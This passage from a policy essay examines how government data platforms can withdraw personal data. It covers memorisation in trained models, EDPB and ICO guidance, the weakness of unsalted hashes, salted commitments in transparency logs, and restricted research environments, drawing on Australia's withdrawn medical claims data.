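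Whoever is responsible for the data must show with evidence that nobody can extract personal data from the model, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that the assessment should allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. A developer who offers the model only through a website should therefore consider what someone could do with leaked weights.

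The models in the Enron experiment would almost certainly fail this standard. A third of the phone numbers that appeared once can be recovered, so the likelihood is far from insignificant. The evidence is much better for the privately trained models in the study by Noor and colleagues, but it leaves some doubt. The researchers tested 800 different contact details in each model. Finding no leaks among 800 randomly chosen people is still consistent with a true rate of almost 0.4%, or 75 people in a dataset of 20,000. A developer who still has the dataset can and should test every record before deleting it.

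An anonymous model falls outside Europe's data protection law, so its developer could in principle keep using it after the withdrawal. Keeping and running a model that is not anonymous counts as processing personal data and needs a legal basis. Companies often rely on "legitimate interest", but CMS reports that the EDPB does not accept this as a default and expects a three-step assessment that weighs the developer's interest against people's rights. The EDPB's opinion does not bind regulators in India or the United States, but a platform anywhere could sensibly apply the same test to the models it hosts.

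The obvious fix, republishing the withdrawn transcripts with the phone numbers masked, could also make the problem worse. An attacker trying to recover numbers from the old models needs the text that came before each number, and the masked transcripts would supply it. The ministry should first find out which developers trained models on the original dataset and ask them to retrain or withdraw those models. If anyone has already downloaded the models' weights, it would be safer not to publish the masked transcripts at all.

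## Whether permanent records can coexist with withdrawing personal data

A ministry that withdraws its helpline transcripts to protect callers needs every copy deleted, but researchers looking for unannounced edits to government data need old copies kept in many places outside the ministry's control. Signed versions and public logs help the researchers, but they can also make a mistaken release of personal data permanent.

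### How far a recall can reach

Australia's health department took down its medical claims data on the day it learned that researchers could decrypt the provider numbers. By then people had downloaded the files about 1,500 times. The researchers probably re-identified a few patients afterwards, and anyone with a copy could have tried the same. The case ended with a binding undertaking to improve. The report by the privacy regulator, the OAIC, describes no attempt to retrieve the copies, and the department probably had no list of people to contact because anyone could download the files.

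The regulator kept some power over the organisations that held copies. If an organisation covered by Australian privacy law re-identified a patient, the result would count as personal information and the law would apply to it. But the regulator would first have to find out about the re-identification, and it could do little if an unknown person abroad was responsible.

If a platform requires a login, as AIKosh does, its operators can see who downloaded each file and can at least ask them to delete their copies. But AIKosh's terms preserve the licence the contributor chose, and many open licences cannot be revoked. A developer might therefore still have copyright permission to share a file that the ministry has withdrawn for privacy reasons.

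Old copies were useful in the United States, where Freilich and Kesselheim used them to show that agencies had altered 99 health datasets without telling users. But if the Harvard archive, which signs its copies of American data, had also held the Australian claims, an insurer offered a copy today could use the archive's signature to confirm that it was genuine.

An archive can reduce this risk by restricting access to a file withdrawn for privacy reasons and keeping only its hash public. It should still let an independent reviewer examine the file, because an agency could cite privacy to hide an embarrassing table. Archives can copy tables that describe no individuals, such as rainfall records, without these restrictions.

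Archiving AIKosh is harder because its terms forbid users to monitor or copy its content, by software or by hand, without written permission from IndiaAI. A university that wanted to record hashes and keep old versions would probably need consent from IndiaAI, the body it was checking. IndiaAI could solve this by giving a few outside institutions standing permission.

### Why a plain hash can give a person away

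The usual compromise is to put hashes in the public log and keep the data elsewhere. If the ministry has to withdraw the data, it deletes the files, and only the hashes remain in the log. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse SHA-256 to recover a record.

An attacker can instead hash every possible record. Suppose each record contains only a birth year, a sex and an Indian postcode, which makes about 4 million combinations. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second could hash them all in four seconds and store the results in 128 megabytes. The attacker could then look up any hash from the log to find the matching record. Adding the day and month of birth would increase the hashing time to about 24 minutes.

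The search is even shorter for someone who knows the person. If each record also contains one of 500 diagnosis codes, a neighbour who knows the other details has only 500 possibilities to try. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization* reports a similar warning from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, that a hash is easier to reverse if the attacker knows it came from, say, a Spanish phone number belonging to a particular operator.

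A single hash of a large file is usually safe, because nobody can guess a million records at once. A hash tree is riskier because it hashes each record separately. To prove that record 5 belongs to a dataset of eight, the platform sends the user H6, the hash of the neighbouring record. The user can then test guesses about record 6.

Withdrawing one record can also expose it. Suppose a ministry removes a row from a table of a million and publishes the rest as version 2, while the root hash of version 1 stays in the log. Someone who has only version 2, but knows where the missing row was, can try each of the 4 million possible records there until the root hash matches version 1's. Each attempt takes about 21 hashes, so trying them all takes less than a minute and a half on the same laptop.

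### Adding a secret value to each record

A secret random value, called a salt, prevents this guessing. Before hashing a record x, the ministry generates a salt r of 32 random bytes and joins the two together:

C = SHA-256(r ‖ x)

The ministry uses C in place of the record's plain hash. C is called a commitment because the ministry cannot later substitute a different record that matches it. An auditor can check the record by recomputing C from r and x, which the ministry supplies. An attacker without r would have to guess both r and the record, and r has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

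If the person later withdraws, the ministry deletes the record and its salt but leaves C in place. The hash tree is unchanged, so proofs for all the other records remain valid. Without the salt, nobody can test a guess against C, and even someone who kept a copy of the record could not show that C refers to it.

| What the log contains | Who can link the entry to a person |
|---|---|
| The record itself | Anyone who recognises the person |
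| A plain hash | Anyone who can list the possible records |
| A salted hash, while the salt exists | Anyone who has the salt and can list the possible records |
| A salted hash, after every copy of the salt is gone | Nobody, unless the salt was predictable or the hash method breaks |

Every record needs its own salt. If a whole file shared one, the ministry would have to reveal it to prove a single record, and the recipient could then guess all the others. The ministry should also generate each salt independently, because if it calculated them all from one master key, it could recreate any salt after deleting it. Storing separate salts for a million records takes only 32 megabytes.

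Some commitments hide a record even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. In the best-known design, the Pedersen commitment, the ministry calculates C = gˣhʳ, where x is the record written as a number, r is the secret value, and g and h are public values. For any other record, some value of r would give the same C, so nobody can tell from C alone which record the ministry used. But anyone who could calculate that other r could pass off a false record as the original, and a powerful quantum computer could do this. For a log meant to last decades, a hash with a longer salt, such as 64 bytes, is probably better. For any guessed record, an enormous number of such salts would produce the same hash, and no known quantum attack makes it practical to substitute a false record.

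### Who should hold the salts

The organisation responsible for the personal data should keep the salts on a system separate from the log. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) recommend this arrangement for blockchains, which are logs copied across many computers that agree on each new entry. The log's operator needs only the commitments. For the helpline transcripts, the ministry would keep the salts and give an auditor only those needed for a particular check.

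The ministry needs to back up the salts, because if it loses them it can no longer prove that any record is genuine. But if a salt remains in a forgotten backup after someone withdraws, the log entry can still be linked to that person. One encrypted backup in a known location is therefore safer than copies scattered across several offices.

This method cannot recall open data. Anyone who wants to check an individual record in a public download needs its salt, so the publisher would have to distribute the salts with the files. In the Australian case, people might have had 1,500 copies of both, and deleting the department's own copy would not have affected them. Salts are useful when few people have the data, or when the public can see only the log.

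Deletable salts also give a dishonest ministry a way to hide tampering. It could falsify a record, delete the salt once an auditor took an interest, and claim that the person had withdrawn. To discourage this, the ministry should log a signed notice each time it deletes a salt, and an outside body should see the withdrawal request before approving the deletion. The public would not learn whose record it was, but a sudden run of deletions before an audit would be obvious.

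The notice should give its reasons as standard codes, because a free-text entry such as "removed at the request of Ramesh" would repeat, in a permanent log, the disclosure the ministry was trying to undo.

### What data protection authorities accept

The EDPB's guidelines, adopted in final form in July 2026, treat a salted hash of personal data as personal data too. Once the salt is deleted, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data, provided nobody has leaked the salt or broken the hash method. The EDPB considers unsalted hashes generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain. It is also wary of encryption, because even a well-chosen method will eventually become breakable if the log is permanent.

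Organisations cannot refuse to erase personal data on the grounds that deletion is technically impossible. The EDPB expects them to plan for erasure before they record anything, so that they can anonymise whatever remains when someone asks. It accepts that a record stripped of its meaning may stay in place so that people can verify the rest. Deleting a salt in a hash tree leaves such a record.

The guidelines are less clear about whether to use hashes at all. One passage describes a keyed hash or a commitment as preferable when an organisation has to put personal data on a blockchain. Another advises against recording personal data there in hashed form because it is difficult to rectify or erase. The two passages are consistent if read as advice to keep personal data off the chain where possible and to use commitments only when the data has to go there.

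During the consultation, some respondents wanted the EDPB to approve particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant. The EDPB (2026) declined in its report on the responses, and also rejected the view that a blockchain's permanence overrides data protection law. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final text for not explaining when hashing makes data anonymous after the *SRB* ruling. This matters to a state platform because the ruling suggests that a commitment might be anonymous for a reader of the log while remaining personal data for the ministry that holds the salt. The guidelines do not settle the point.

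Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar approach to erasure. Its *How does data protection law apply to blockchains?* suggests keeping personal data outside the chain and recording only a pointer, usually with a hash. When someone asks for erasure, the organisation deletes the personal data and the pointer leads nowhere. The ICO adds that this helps only if nobody can link the pointer to a person. A plain hash of a short record would not meet that condition, so the hash needs a salt. The ICO (2025) consulted on draft guidance on these technologies from August to November 2025.

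The AEPD disputes that blockchains are permanent. Its *Blockchain and the right to erasure* (2024) describes a test on a network running Ethereum software, in which a set of known organisations approved new blocks. The AEPD located one user's data, wrote a new version of the software that tolerated the gaps left by deletion, and had the computers in the network run it. Besides the blocks, it examined receipts and program storage, which can contain the same personal data. The AEPD presents the test as a demonstration, not a finished product.

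Its result depends on the AEPD's definition of integrity as the ability to detect changes that one party makes alone. Under that definition, an erasure that all the participants agree to and document does not violate integrity. A transparency log could work the same way. If a contributor typed a patient's name into a dataset's title, the operator and the outside witnesses could jointly sign a notice and remove the entry's text while keeping its hash. Witnesses who were easily pressured could let the operator remove inconvenient entries the same way, so the platform should reserve the procedure for mistakes that salts cannot fix.

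A state platform probably doesn't need a blockchain. ICO's *How do you apply data protection by design to blockchain?* suggests that one may be appropriate if several parties who do not trust each other write to the record and all need the same view of it. Many institutions contribute to AIKosh, but one operator already receives their files. A log run by that operator and checked by witnesses would give everyone the same view, with fewer copies to correct than a blockchain. The EDPB excludes records controlled by a single organisation from part of its guidelines, though it thinks the protective measures could still be useful for such records.

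### Names in a public log

A public log used to detect false uploads also reveals who signed them. Sigstore's public log records the identity in each certificate, which may be an employee's email address. An official who uploaded one controversial table could remain publicly linked to it long after leaving the ministry. Volunteers who record their dialect for a speech dataset have even less reason to accept a permanent public entry.

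Replacing the name with a public key does not necessarily remove personal data from the record. The EDPB regards a public key as personal data if someone could reasonably use it to identify the person behind it, and it applies limits on storage to both the key and what the person signed with it. Using the same key for many uploads also links them.

For most government data, the institution should sign in its own name. It would keep a private register of which employee approved each upload and delete old entries on a schedule. Developers would still know which institution to hold responsible. But an outside investigator would need the institution's cooperation to find out whose account an intruder had used, so an auditor should be able to inspect the register.

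Contributors who need more protection from their own institution could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are on the approved list without revealing who they are. However, nobody could then trace a poisoned file to its contributor unless the design let some trusted body uncover the contributor's identity. For volunteers, the participant codes that let a ministry withdraw one person's rows would be enough, as long as the ministry keeps those codes out of the published files.

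### Checking data that few people may see

Restricting access to a dataset makes recalling it realistic, but excludes most of the people who might notice a silent edit. Publishing the dataset's root hash, built from salted records, helps because approved users can each confirm that they received the version in the log, and a later change would produce a different root. Outsiders would learn that something had changed, but not what.

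A **trusted research environment** lets approved people analyse data on a secure system without taking a copy away. England's OpenSAFELY does this with family doctors' records. Researchers write their programs using made-up records, and the system runs the programs on the real ones. Staff check the results before releasing them. A public log shows each run, so the public can follow how researchers use the data without seeing patients' records.

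Training a model in such an environment would need an extra check, because the weights can contain memorised records. Once the developer takes the weights off the platform, the ministry has much the same problem as with a downloaded file, and unlearning is hard to verify. If the model stayed on the platform and was offered as a service, the ministry could still withdraw it.

Auditors can still examine data after it is withdrawn from the public. After Australia withdrew its claims data, a taskforce that included specialists from the national statistics bureau and the research group Data61 continued to analyse it, as did the Melbourne researchers. The university team provided the more independent scrutiny, because the taskforce was made up of government bodies.

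People can also rely on an audit for data or access conditions it didn't cover. Australia's health department did this when it relied on a review of restricted prescription records before publishing the larger dataset to everyone. An audit report should therefore give the root hash of the data examined and the access conditions the auditor assumed, so that readers can see when a new version or a wider release needs a new audit.

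With tiered release, a platform makes some data open and restricts the rest. AIKosh, for example, has open, restricted and private settings, but a contributor who controls access to a restricted dataset can deny access to a critic. The platform could prevent this by requiring every contributor of restricted data to give an independent auditor access. Australia also adopted tiers after withdrawing its data. The department stopped publishing medical and prescription records that could be linked, and supplied them only to approved research organisations under a formal agreement.

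A platform can open a restricted dataset after an auditor has tested it, but restricting an open one does not remove copies that people have already made. New datasets about individuals should therefore start in the restricted tier, even if the contributor expects to open them within months.
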